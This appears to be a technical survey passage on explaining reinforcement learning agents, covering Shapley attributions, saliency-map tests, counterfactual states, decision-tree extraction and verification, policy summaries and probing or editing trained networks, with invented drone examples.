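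The proof does not settle what v should be. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, define v differently for explanations of behaviour, outcomes and predictions. For behaviour, v is the probability of the chosen action. For outcomes, v is the agent's expected return if its policy sees only the available features in the current state. For predictions, v is someone's estimate of the return based on those features, while the agent itself still sees everything.

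Suppose the delivery drone is close to a building in calm air, and its policy uses its position but ignores the wind. The reward is 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise, so the returns below are probabilities of success. In this state, climbing succeeds 95% of the time and the only other action succeeds 45% of the time. All the numbers are invented.

| What v measures | Neither feature | Position only | Wind only | Both | Share of position | Share of wind |
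|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of climbing | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Outcome: success if the policy has only these features | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Prediction: an observer's forecast of success | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the bottom row, revealing position raises the forecast by 0.2 if it comes first and by 0.3 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.25. The wind's share, calculated the same way, is also 0.25. In the other two rows the wind's share is zero, because the policy would do the same thing without it.

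A feature that the policy ignores can therefore decide whether it succeeds. As with the robot on the wet floor, a gale would not change the top row, but the climb might end in a collision with the wall. Despite its name, the middle row would not reveal the danger either, because it measures only how features affect success through the policy's choices. An engineer who compared the rows might notice that the wind affects the forecast but not the action, and suspect that the policy should use it.

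Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with noughts and crosses. Their agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw and the correct value estimate is zero in every position. The shares for predictions are therefore all zero. But when the opponent is about to complete a line, the opponent's two marks get the largest shares for outcomes, because an agent that could not see them would probably fail to block.

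In their version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the same feature gets attributions with opposite signs, depending on what is being explained. The secret code has two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that exactly one letter is right, so the code must be AB or BA. This clue gets a large positive attribution for the agent's next guess and for the outcome of that guess, because it rules out other codes. Its attribution for the value estimate is large and negative, because the alternative clue, no letters right, would have revealed the code. Reading the value estimate's attributions as reasons for the guess would therefore get the clue's role backwards. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, concluded that Shapley values applied to a value function explain its predictions but do not explain the agent's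 performance.

Shares of a prediction do not show whether the prediction is accurate, and Beechey and colleagues say that evaluating accuracy is not their goal. If the drone's true chance of success were 50%, the shares in the bottom row would still add up to the difference between 0.4 and 0.9.

Defining v also requires choosing how to model what the policy would do without some of its features, since it normally receives all of them. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional approach, which averages the policy's behaviour over the states it visits that match the available features. The marginal approach instead fills in each missing feature with values from other states, as if the features were independent.

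In their road-sign example, a car passes two junctions. The sign at the first has a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second has a left arrow and a distance of 2 miles. The car follows only the arrows. For the first turn, the marginal approach gives the arrow a share of 0.5 and the distance 0. The conditional approach gives each 0.25, because the distance alone identifies the junction, and hence the turn. The marginal result is closer to how the car works, but computing it means testing the policy on signs that never occur, such as a right arrow with 2 miles, and a neural network's response to such an input may mean very little. The conditional share of 0.25 for distance does not establish that the policy uses distance, so readers cannot interpret such a figure without knowing which approach produced it.

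Exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical, because n features form 2ⁿ sets. Beechey and colleagues' largest example, Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 board, has 16 features, 65,536 sets and about 175,000 states, and they describe it as near the feasible limit. For larger problems, researchers use sampling and other shortcuts, which are the subject of *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

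### Testing what people read into the scores

A saliency map or a Shapley value can be correct by its own definition and still mislead, because people use it to draw conclusions about what the agent has learned. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examines how often researchers check those conclusions. Of 90 papers reviewed, 11 used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

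Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims of their own. They used ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that lets an experimenter alter the game itself, for example by moving the bricks, and then draws the screen as usual. A blur, by contrast, changes only the pixels and can produce images that the game would never show. If an agent has learned a concept like "gap in the wall", its saliency map should highlight the gap in much the same way wherever the gap is.

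The first claim was that agents learn to aim at tunnels in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Good agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, so that the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly, and the tunnel is bright on the saliency map. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the brightness of the tunnel changed with its position. Moving the ball and paddle across as well did not restore the original pattern, so the agent was not simply responding to the presence of a tunnel.

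The second claim is the most relevant to competency. In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the score display was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's own character. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways: they froze it, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it with random numbers. Over the first 1,000 steps of play in 50 samples, all four changes affected the agent's accumulated reward, typically because it died early, and resetting or randomizing the score clearly damaged its play. Yet the score's saliency over time stayed close to the original in every condition. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one of the four correlations was statistically significant, so a supervisor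 watching the map would have had almost no sign that the agent was failing.

The third claim, based on watching saliency maps, was that Amidar's enemies become more salient as they approach because the agent has learned to look out for nearby danger. The researchers found little evidence of this pattern. Over 1,000 frames, distance and saliency were weakly correlated, and the sign of the correlation varied between enemies. When the researchers deliberately moved the enemies, no correlation exceeded 0.07 in magnitude.

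These tests covered one agent in each of two games, and the researchers picked hypotheses that looked interesting or were already popular. The tests therefore show that plausible readings can be wrong, but not how often. In Breakout, the saliency map may also have been faithful to an odd policy. The agent might respond to tunnels on only one side of the screen, which would make the human description "aims at tunnels" wrong, rather than the map. Anyone relying on that description could still mispredict how the agent plays on a rearranged board. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses and then testing them by intervention. The hint-pixel experiment fits this advice because its researchers controlled the cause.

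Another check, which takes less work, tests whether a map depends on what the network has learned. The experimenter replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and draws the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be explaining the trained policy. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check for image classifiers, and *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) applied it to game-playing agents. The popular blur-based measure depended little on the weights of the output layer, which produces the network's final preferences between actions. Focusing the measure on a specific action corrected this, which supports Puri and colleagues' complaint that the original score is too indiscriminate. Passing the check is only a minimum requirement, because people can still draw a false explanation, such as the one about tunnels, from a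 map that depends on every weight in the network.

A more general difficulty is that Shapley values don't determine how a policy will respond to a small change in an input. Suppose that a drone's policy has a single input, the wind speed, and that its average probability of climbing over all wind speeds is 0.5. The wind is now 6 metres per second, and the probability is 0.9. Since the shares must add up to the difference, the wind's share is 0.4. Two policies can both have this share even if a rise in wind speed to 6.5 makes one more likely to climb and the other less likely, because differences at other speeds can keep their averages equal. Any rule that predicts the effect of the rise from the share alone gives the same answer for both policies, so it is wrong about one of them.

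Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues generalise this point in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete (the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline) and linear (Shapley's second property). SHAP meets both conditions, as does integrated gradients, which adds up a network's sensitivity along a path from a reference input to the actual one. For moderately rich classes of models, such as neural networks, these scores can do no better than random guessing at answering certain questions about the model's behaviour, including how its output responds to small changes in the input.

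The theorem describes what can happen in the worst case, when the person reading the scores knows nothing else about the model. If the policy is known to be linear, the share does reveal the direction of the response. The theorem does not cover the blur score, because its values do not add up to any particular quantity, but that is no reason to trust the score. An easy remedy is to run the policy with the wind at 6.5 and see how it responds. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend deciding exactly what you want to know about the model, then evaluating it repeatedly to find out.

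### Counterfactual states

Counterfactual explanations similarly look for a state close to the original one in which the policy would choose a different action. For the drone, the explanation might be that it would have taken the detour if the gusts had been 3 metres per second stronger. Unlike an attribution score, this is a claim about what the policy does with a specific input, so anyone can check it by running the policy once. Saulières notes that such methods are still under-represented in reinforcement learning research.

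Altering an input image's pixels directly tends to produce screens that no game would display. In a 2019 study of Atari agents, Olson and colleagues instead used a generative network to create altered game states in which the agent takes a different action. A later method, GANterfactual-RL, groups recorded states by the action the agent took in each. It trains one network to translate states from one group to another, and a second to distinguish translated states from real ones. The first network's output becomes more realistic as it learns to produce states that the second classifies as real. The method needs only a set of recorded transitions, but it does not account for how states follow one another.

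In a sequential task, states with similar features can be many actions apart. A drone on one side of a long wall may be a metre from a drone on the other side by its coordinates, but need a minute to get there. Gajcin and Dusparic designed RACCER to account for this. It searches for a counterfactual state that the agent can reach in few actions, along a path that the policy would be likely to follow and that depends little on chance. One version searches a tree of possible action sequences. Two others, RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind, use an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the best candidates over many generations. RACCER-Advance searches forward from the present for events that would change the decision. RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and searches for a different past that would have led to a different decision now.

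Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, put all four methods into a software library called EARL and compared them on a simulated bike-sharing scheme. The agent moves up to 10 bikes at a time between five stations. It receives a large penalty for shortages and a very small one for each bike moved. A state has 38 features, such as the number of bikes at each station and the weather. From 306 recorded states, the researchers selected 100 with a large gap between the best and worst action. Every method found a counterfactual for 99% of them.

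| Method | Preparation | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Over half a day | Under 0.001 s | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER, tree search | None | 191 s | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 s | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 s | 59% | 100% |

A state counted as plausible if it met constraints such as no station holding more bikes than it has room for. The three versions of RACCER score 100% on plausibility because they only consider states that the simulator can produce. GANterfactual-RL is fast enough to answer an operator immediately, but nearly one in five of its answers is an impossible state. Even the method that changes the fewest features changes about 12 of the 38, which makes it hard to tell which one altered the decision.

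The 99% is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers accepted any change in the agent's action instead of specifying which alternative they wanted. A state in which the agent moved nine bikes instead of ten would apparently qualify. They report no tests with users and list this as a limitation.

None of these measures concerns success. Gajcin and colleagues introduce counterfactual explanations with a walking robot that justifies turning left by showing that it would have fallen into a hole had it gone straight. That example changes the action in a fixed state and follows the consequences, whereas the methods in the comparison change the state until the action changes, without following what happens next. A different action may not change the result. At the car's first junction, for example, left and right are equally short routes to the destination. To find out whether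 moving the bikes elsewhere would have prevented a shortage, one would have to keep running the simulator after each choice and count the missing bikes.

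## Readable copies and summaries of a whole policy

To know how the drone will fly the rest of the route, a dispatcher needs an account of the whole policy, not just an explanation of one climb. This could be a readable copy of the policy that she can follow from take-off to landing, or a selection of recordings that shows how the drone tends to behave. Because the copy is simplified and the recordings omit most flights, either may leave out what decides whether the parcel arrives.

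### Extracting a decision tree

Decision trees make good copies because each action follows from a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the state. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, probably the best-known algorithm for extracting such a tree from a trained network. It builds on DAgger and adds weights for the cost of mistakes. Each round has four steps:

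1. Run the current tree for several episodes and record the states it visits. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the original network acts instead.
2. Label each recorded state with the action the network would take there, and add these examples to the ones from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a sample from all the examples, choosing each state with probability proportional to w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), the network's value for the state minus its value for the worst action.
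4. Fit a new tree to the sample with a standard algorithm.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best in tests. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of 10 games each.

The weight in step 3 is the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in a state, which is the most value a wrong action could lose. If the drone is over an open field and its three actions have Q-values of 50, 49 and 48, the weight is 2. Beside a wall, the Q-values might be 50, 20 and −100, which gives a weight of 150. A visit to the wall is then 75 times as likely to enter the sample as a visit to the field, so the tree uses its limited number of branches where errors do the most damage. When a training method produces action probabilities but no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability instead.

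The weighting is based on an exact identity. If the copy chooses one action, a, in state s and the original policy takes over immediately afterwards, the expected return falls by V(s) − Q(s, a). The sum of these losses over the states the copy visits in a run equals, on average, the difference between the two policies' expected returns.

Bastani and colleagues also construct a task in which a copy can have high fidelity and a low return, or the reverse. In a version with ten decisions, the agent starts in the middle of a row of squares. A side door eight steps to the left leads to a prize of 30, and there is a prize of 29.5 nine steps to the right. The original policy walks left and takes the door. A copy that always goes left has 90% fidelity, because it agrees with the original on nine of the ten decisions, but it walks past the door and gets nothing. A copy that always goes right gets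 29.5 with only 10% fidelity.

The copy that goes right would be a good replacement for the original, but it would explain the original badly because anyone who relied on it would predict the wrong direction. VIPER's weights have a similar but milder effect. They make the tree a better controller but a less reliable description of what the network does in states where the choice of action matters little.

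### Agreement and return in practice

Bastani and colleagues report the returns of their trees but not how often the trees agree with the networks. In Pong, the network and a tree with 769 nodes both won every point, for the maximum score of 21. DAgger without the weights needed a tree with 7,967 nodes for the same score. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014 and the network scored 4,189. Nobody could read a tree of that size, although a computer can still analyse it. A tree with a single question was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart.

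A surrogate can only explain a policy in terms of the surrogate's own inputs. The Pong network took the screen as input, but the tree received the coordinates and speeds of the ball and paddle, so it could not have revealed that the network relied on anything else on the screen, such as the hint pixels that Greydanus and colleagues planted.

Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019), in *MoËT*, measured fidelity and return separately for VIPER's trees. On the cart-pole task, a tree with 97% fidelity balanced the pole for all 200 steps, as the network did. At that fidelity, the tree disagrees with the network about six times in 200 steps, and evidently none of those disagreements made the pole fall. In Lunar Lander, where the agent has to set a spacecraft down gently, the best tree scored about 215 and the network it copied scored 190.9. Some of that lead may be luck, because the researchers picked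 the best of many trees. Even so, the result shows that one cannot simply assume that the original succeeds as often as its copy.

MoËT is a mixture of small trees, with a linear formula that decides which tree to use. It addresses a weakness of ordinary trees, which usually test one variable at a time and so can only approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase. In a small maze where the correct move depends on which side of a diagonal the agent is on, VIPER needed 9 nodes for a 5 × 5 grid and 21 for a 10 × 10 grid, while MoËT needed 3 for both. On cart-pole, MoËT reached over 99% fidelity with a one-line rule that pushes right if a weighted sum of the four measurements exceeds −1.

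Trees also have limits that better fitting cannot remove. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree that approximates the network poorly will also perform poorly, and proposes training a readable tree from the start. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size, so a large tree does not prove that the policy is complicated.

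### What a proof about a tree covers

Bastani and colleagues chose decision trees mainly because computers can prove things about them. One of their tests was a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent, so the player only has to keep the ball from getting past the paddle. The network lasted the full 250 steps in all 50 test games, and a 31-node tree also played perfectly.

The researchers then tried to prove that the tree never loses. They only needed to show that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies from its new position. The ball moves in straight lines and the tree divides the states along straight boundaries, so they could express the claim as a logical formula of linear inequalities. They gave the formula's negation to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true.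 If none exist, the claim is proved.

Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The researchers could fix this by adding one question at the top of the tree or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses.

The tree thus had a fault despite its perfect score. This is not surprising, since 50 games without a loss are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a loss rate of up to 5.8%. The starting position that defeated the tree did not defeat the network, and Bastani and colleagues say they have no way of knowing whether other positions would. The proof for the repaired tree does not apply to the network.

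For cart-pole, Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for the first 10 steps of a 200-step task and with a linear approximation of the physics. The researchers also checked whether the controller is stable, meaning that the cart and pole settle at the target position. Neither the network nor the tree was stable, despite perfect scores, because the reward depended only on keeping the pole from falling. The researchers did prove stability for a tree extracted from a different controller, but only for starting states very close to the target.

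A third property, robustness, is the largest change in the inputs that is certain to leave the chosen action unchanged. Computing it requires no model of the environment, and took under three seconds per state for the Atari Pong tree. For a comparable network, a specialised verification program took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. High robustness does not mean that a policy will succeed, since a drone that steers into a wall is highly robust if it would still do so after any small change in the wind.

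### State machines, linear pieces and logical rules

A decision tree that takes only the current observation as input cannot copy a policy that uses memory. A recurrent network's memory is a list of numbers that it updates at each step. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2019) turn such a network into a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of memory states and a table of transitions between them. They insert two small networks that convert the memory and the observations into a limited number of discrete codes, and usually train the policy further to restore its performance. They then run the policy, record which memory code follows each combination of memory code and observation code, and merge states that behave identically.

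For the drone, the result might be a machine with the states "approaching the gap", "waiting for a lull" and "crossing", where a gust moves it from approaching to waiting. These machines can be small. One that plays Pong perfectly has only three memory states and ten kinds of observation. Its score is evidence of high return, but it doesn't establish that the machine makes the same moves as the original network, because many different machines could win every game. To test that, one would have to give both the same observations and compare their moves. The transition table also comes from recorded runs, so it may have no entry for a combination of state and observation that never occurred in them.

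Continuous actions call for a different kind of copy. In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) place reference points among the states, assign each state to its nearest point, and fit a linear formula for the action in each resulting cell. They start with one cell and 100 recorded episodes. They then use the original policy's Q-function to evaluate the formula's actions in states far from the reference point, and the states with the lowest values become candidates for new cells. A clustering algorithm places new points among these candidates, and the fitting starts again.

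In the Mountain Car task, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. One copy has just three formulas, and the one for the middle of the valley is

force = −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567,

where x is the car's position and v its velocity. At x = −0.573 and v = 0 the force is −0.51, a push to the left. If the car is already moving right at 0.03, the force is +0.69. The formula thus lets the car gain speed in the direction it is already moving. In the cell furthest to the right, the car simply applies full force towards the exit.

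The table gives average results over 20 runs of the method, along with a variant that places new cells at random.

| Task | Original's return | Guided copy's return | Formulas | Random copy's return | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Goal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
| Bipedal Walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

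Guidance from the Q-function mostly makes the copies smaller, not better. The walker's copy loses 28% of the return. It is also hardly readable, because its 117 formulas, each with 24 inputs and 4 outputs, contain about 11,700 numbers. Candidate selection is also cruder than VIPER's weighting, because a state can have a low value when the situation is hopeless, even if the formula's action is the best one available.

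Deproost and colleagues report returns but don't measure how closely the actions match. Returns also don't show how often a policy succeeds. In Simple Goal, the agent gets points for progress towards a goal, plus 10 for reaching it or −10 for falling into a pit. The copy's loss of 1.7 points could come from one extra fall in about 15 runs, or from roughly one extra run in six that ends just short of the goal when time runs out. A slower route alone cannot explain the loss, because progress adds up to the same total by any route.

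A set of logical rules is closer to how a person would describe a policy. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a learning program that takes a vocabulary of conditions and a record of what the agent did, then searches for the shortest set of rules that fits. In one task, two robots deliver shelves in a simulated warehouse. A typical rule is that a robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one square to the north.

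The researchers measure agreement by the activation rate, which is the percentage of the agent's uses of a given action that the rules reproduce at the same step. In the warehouse, the overall rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30%, so readable rules can still miss most of what the robots do. The rate was much higher for loading a shelf than for moving around, and it stayed fairly high when the researchers tested the rules in larger warehouses. Producing an action at the wrong time does not lower the rate, so a rule to load in every state would score 100% for loading. The learning program discourages such rules, but readers cannot tell from the rate alone how often a rule applies when the robot does something else.

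Veronese and colleagues also found evidence that return does not determine behaviour. The rules they extracted during training kept changing after the agents' return had levelled off. In a game where two agents defend a target from a third, the defenders' rules differed from each other nearly as much as from the attacker's, probably because each defender had learned to cover a different place. Since the rules capture only part of each policy, some of these differences may come from the extraction.

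### Clips of important moments

Instead of simplifying the policy, one can show people recordings of it. A thousand flights are too many to watch, so an algorithm has to choose. In *HIGHLIGHTS* (2018), Amir and Amir rank states by the gap between the best and worst actions:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

If the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is the quantity VIPER uses as a weight. The algorithm runs the agent many times and keeps a short list of the highest-ranking states. Each state becomes a clip that includes the steps just before and after it. To avoid showing similar clips, a variant adds a state only if it is more important than the most similar state already on the list.

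*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang et al., 2018) presents a related method. A state is critical if acting at random there would be much worse than acting well, measured as the gap between the value of the best action and the average value of all actions. (For policies that output probabilities, critical states are those in which the policy strongly prefers a few actions.) The table applies both measures to invented Q-values.

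| Q-values of the actions | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.5, 9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5, 0, −5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10, 10, 10, −10 | 20 | 5 |
| 5, −5, −5, −5 | 10 | 7.5 |

The top state has much better prospects than the one below it, but HIGHLIGHTS scores it as only a tenth as important because the choice of action there hardly matters. The third row might represent a drone flying alongside a wall, where only turning into the wall is dangerous. HIGHLIGHTS ranks this state highest, while Huang and colleagues' measure ranks the last row highest, where only one action avoids trouble.

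Neither method samples flights in proportion to how often they occur, so the share of clips that show a crash is not an estimate of the crash rate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recorded flights crash, a rate of 10%. If the ten highest-ranking moments all come from strong gusts between two buildings, where half the flights crash, a viewer will see about five crashes in ten clips. If the crashes instead happen because the network ignores a low battery, its Q-values may be almost equal just before the battery fails. Those moments would then rank low, and all ten clips could show successful flights.

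The second case is more worrying because the ranking relies on the agent's own value estimates, so the summary may never include a danger that the agent has not learned to recognise. The operator can address both cases by counting how many of the 1,000 flights arrived, since the algorithm has already run them all to choose its clips.

### Descriptions and measures of recurring behaviour

Summaries can also be in words. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions such as "when will you do this action?" from an agent's recorded data. A language model translates the question into a database query. The system then describes the matching states using levels such as low and high, groups similar states, and keeps the conditions that are constant within each group. A fixed template turns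 these conditions into text, such as "wind is high AND altitude is low". The researchers also had language models write the text, but the models left out some of the information.

Terra and colleagues' useful innovation is to test the text. They convert it back into rules, compare the rules' actions with the recorded ones, and let the rules control the agent. This gives separate figures for fidelity and performance. Conversion also exposes ambiguities that a reader might overlook. Suppose the drone climbed in 60 of the 100 recorded states with high wind and low altitude, and held its altitude in the other 40. The text could list the same condition under both actions. A rule can give only one action for that condition, so the rule would be to climb, which differs from what the drone did in 40% of those states. Terra and colleagues count such duplicates, and report that the rules perform satisfactorily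 on some tasks.

Some patterns are invisible in any single decision. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, give the example of a music service that responds to 10% of requests with the same song. Each choice may be reasonable by itself, and only the frequency needs explaining. They therefore propose explaining a behaviour, which they define as any function m that assigns a number to a policy, with larger numbers meaning that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For tailgating, it could be

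m(π) = average over o in D of [1 − π(slow down | o)],

where D is a fixed set of observations in which the car ahead is close. If the policy slows down with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three such observations, m is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7)/3 = 0.4.

The researchers demonstrate the idea with a simulated car on a four-lane highway. In the first million training steps, the car learned to avoid collisions by slowing down and keeping to the right, and its survival rate rose from 4% to 37%. By four million steps it was 85%. The car then learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the penalties. To track this change, they picked six observations in which the car had steered or accelerated into a crash, and measured how likely the policy was to repeat those actions.

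The measure depends only on the policy's action probabilities, not on what happens after the policy acts. Rachum and colleagues chose this to avoid random noise and simulations that need a lot of computation. But an icy road could cause more crashes without changing the score. The score may also depend on observations that the policy never encounters. The researchers acknowledge this, noting that a measure of overtaking based on a car 20 metres ahead could miss a policy that overtakes at 10 metres.

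They have not yet implemented a method for explaining behaviours, but they describe how to adapt three existing ones. One of these, COUNTERPOL, searches for the smallest change to a policy that would bring its expected return to a chosen level. This requires running the policy, because return depends on the environment. An adapted version that targets a behaviour score instead would not need any runs. It could show how to make the car tailgate less, but someone would still have to run the new policy to find out whether it crashes less.

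An older tool, ASQ-IT, comes closer to a forecast. It lets users specify how a clip should begin and end, then finds matching clips in recorded runs. An operator could search for flights that enter the gap in a gust and crash, then for flights that enter in a gust and arrive. If the recordings are a fair sample, the two counts give a success rate for those conditions.

### Explaining an outcome after the event

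*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a second model to help identify which steps in an episode decided its outcome. The model predicts the episode's final reward from its full sequence of states and actions, and its structure shows how much each step contributes to the prediction. The steps with the largest weights are those most strongly associated with winning or losing. The method needs only recorded episodes, but the associations it finds may not be causal. For example, a drone often wobbles when it is about to crash, but the wobble may be a symptom of the problem that causes the crash.

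*StateMask* (2023), by Cheng, Wu and colleagues, instead finds important steps by changing the agent's actions. It trains a second network that at each step either keeps the agent's action or replaces it with a random one. The network is trained to replace as many actions as possible while keeping the expected return the same. The important steps are those where the agent's own action has to stay. Random thrusts for a second might make no difference over an open field, but between two buildings they would cause a crash. As with HIGHLIGHTS, a step can be important because the agent handles it well, so importance is not a sign of a fault.

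Other methods trace behaviour back to training. In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (2023), Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues group similar training runs into clusters, leave out one cluster at a time, and retrain the agent. If leaving out the flights in heavy rain changes the drone's decision, those flights are a plausible source of that decision. This is a true experiment, but it requires retraining the agent for every cluster.

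Rachum and colleagues describe a method by Hu and colleagues (2025) that avoids retraining. For each record of experience in a round of training, it calculates the direction in which that record pushes the network's weights, then checks whether moving them that way makes a particular action more likely or raises the estimated return. Removing records that lower the return can speed up learning. But the scores cover only one round, and they miss cases where an update helps the agent collect better experience later. Neither method gives a probability of success, because a decision could trace back to ten thousand training flights in heavy rain that all crashed.

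The difficulty with using past failures to forecast new ones is that an explanation starts from the failure and works backwards. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 flights crashed, and that an analysis of the crashes finds a late turn in 80 of them. The chance of a crash after a late turn depends on how many successful flights also turned late:

| Flights with a late turn | Crashes among them | Crash rate after a late turn | Crash rate otherwise |
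|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 80% | 2% |
| 800 | 80 | 10% | 10% |

A report on the crashes alone would be the same in both cases, even though a late turn is an excellent warning sign in the top row and merely common in the bottom row. Methods that also learn from successful runs, such as EDGE, can tell these cases apart. But EDGE's model has seen the whole episode, including its end, whereas a forecaster has to give a probability before take-off, or at least before the crash.

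A good explanation of a crash can still help an engineer choose what to forecast. If the decisive moment was a late turn in a gust, she can return the simulator to the state just before the turn and run the policy 100 times with different winds. If 90 of the runs crash, the chance of a crash from that state is about 90%. She also needs to know how often flights reach such a state. If 2% of them do, this kind of failure accounts for about 1.8 crashes in every 100 flights. If nearly all of them do, the drone is too dangerous to fly.

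## Case studies of what happens inside trained policies

A surrogate tree can choose the same actions as a network for different reasons, so the two may behave differently in untested conditions. To find out how a network reaches its decisions, some researchers examine one trained network, form a hypothesis about its mechanism, and test the hypothesis on the network's weights and activations. The weights stay fixed after training, and the activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes from each observation to choose an action.

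### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a particular fact from the activations. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the delivery drone's network registers gusts. She records the activations h during many flights, labels each moment as gusty or calm, and fits a vector of weights p so that p · h (each activation times its weight, added up) is high in gusts and low in calm air. If this works on new flights, the activations contain information about gusts. She should also train a probe on the raw sensor readings, because if that one does equally well, the network may have added nothing. (If the labels record whether the flight ended in a crash, the same technique gives a failure predictor.)

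But a network can contain information it never uses. A network that copies the crosswind reading into its second layer but gives the copy zero weight in the third would pass the probe test perfectly. A causal intervention provides stronger evidence because it tests whether the network uses the information. On a calm day, the engineer changes the activations so that the probe outputs "gusty", leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the drone flies as it does in gusts. She could also predict which behaviour will disappear if she changes the weights, and then change them.

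The smallest change that raises the probe's score to a target α is

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p · h) / ‖p‖².

With h = (1, 0) and p = (3, 4), the score is 3. To reach 13, the formula adds 10/25 of p, which gives (2.2, 1.6). A cruder method adds all of p, which gives (4, 4) and a score of 28. An edit that is too large may push the network into a state that never arises in flight, so any odd behaviour might only mean that the edit broke something. An edit with no effect is also ambiguous, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

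### Blinding an agent to one hazard

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates the levels at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines a network that plays the game well. The network receives one small image at a time and has no memory. It outputs action probabilities and a value estimate. Because the coin is the only reward, the value estimate is close to a forecast of whether the agent will finish the level.

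The researchers grouped activations that tend to occur together in one hidden layer, and calculated how much each group contributed to the value estimate. Several groups matched objects in the game, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies. To test this interpretation, they edited the weights by hand to make the agent blind to buzzsaws and, in a separate edit, to enemies moving left. They ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels failed, by cause.

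| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blind to left-moving enemies | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edited agent failed mostly by hitting the hazard that the researchers had tried to blind it to. The buzzsaw edit made collisions with buzzsaws 34 times as frequent and hardly changed other failures. The edit for left-moving enemies also made collisions with right-moving enemies eight times as common, probably because enemies can turn round. The blindness was incomplete, as the bottom row shows. The buzzsaw edit had about 39% of the effect of making buzzsaws truly invisible, and further editing could not raise this above about 50% without harming the agent's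 other abilities. The network must therefore also detect buzzsaws in some other way.

This specific prediction about an untested condition came true, but it covered only the kind of failure, not its frequency. Hilton and colleagues had to run the levels to learn that the frequency was 13%, and that figure holds only for the mix of levels that the generator produces.

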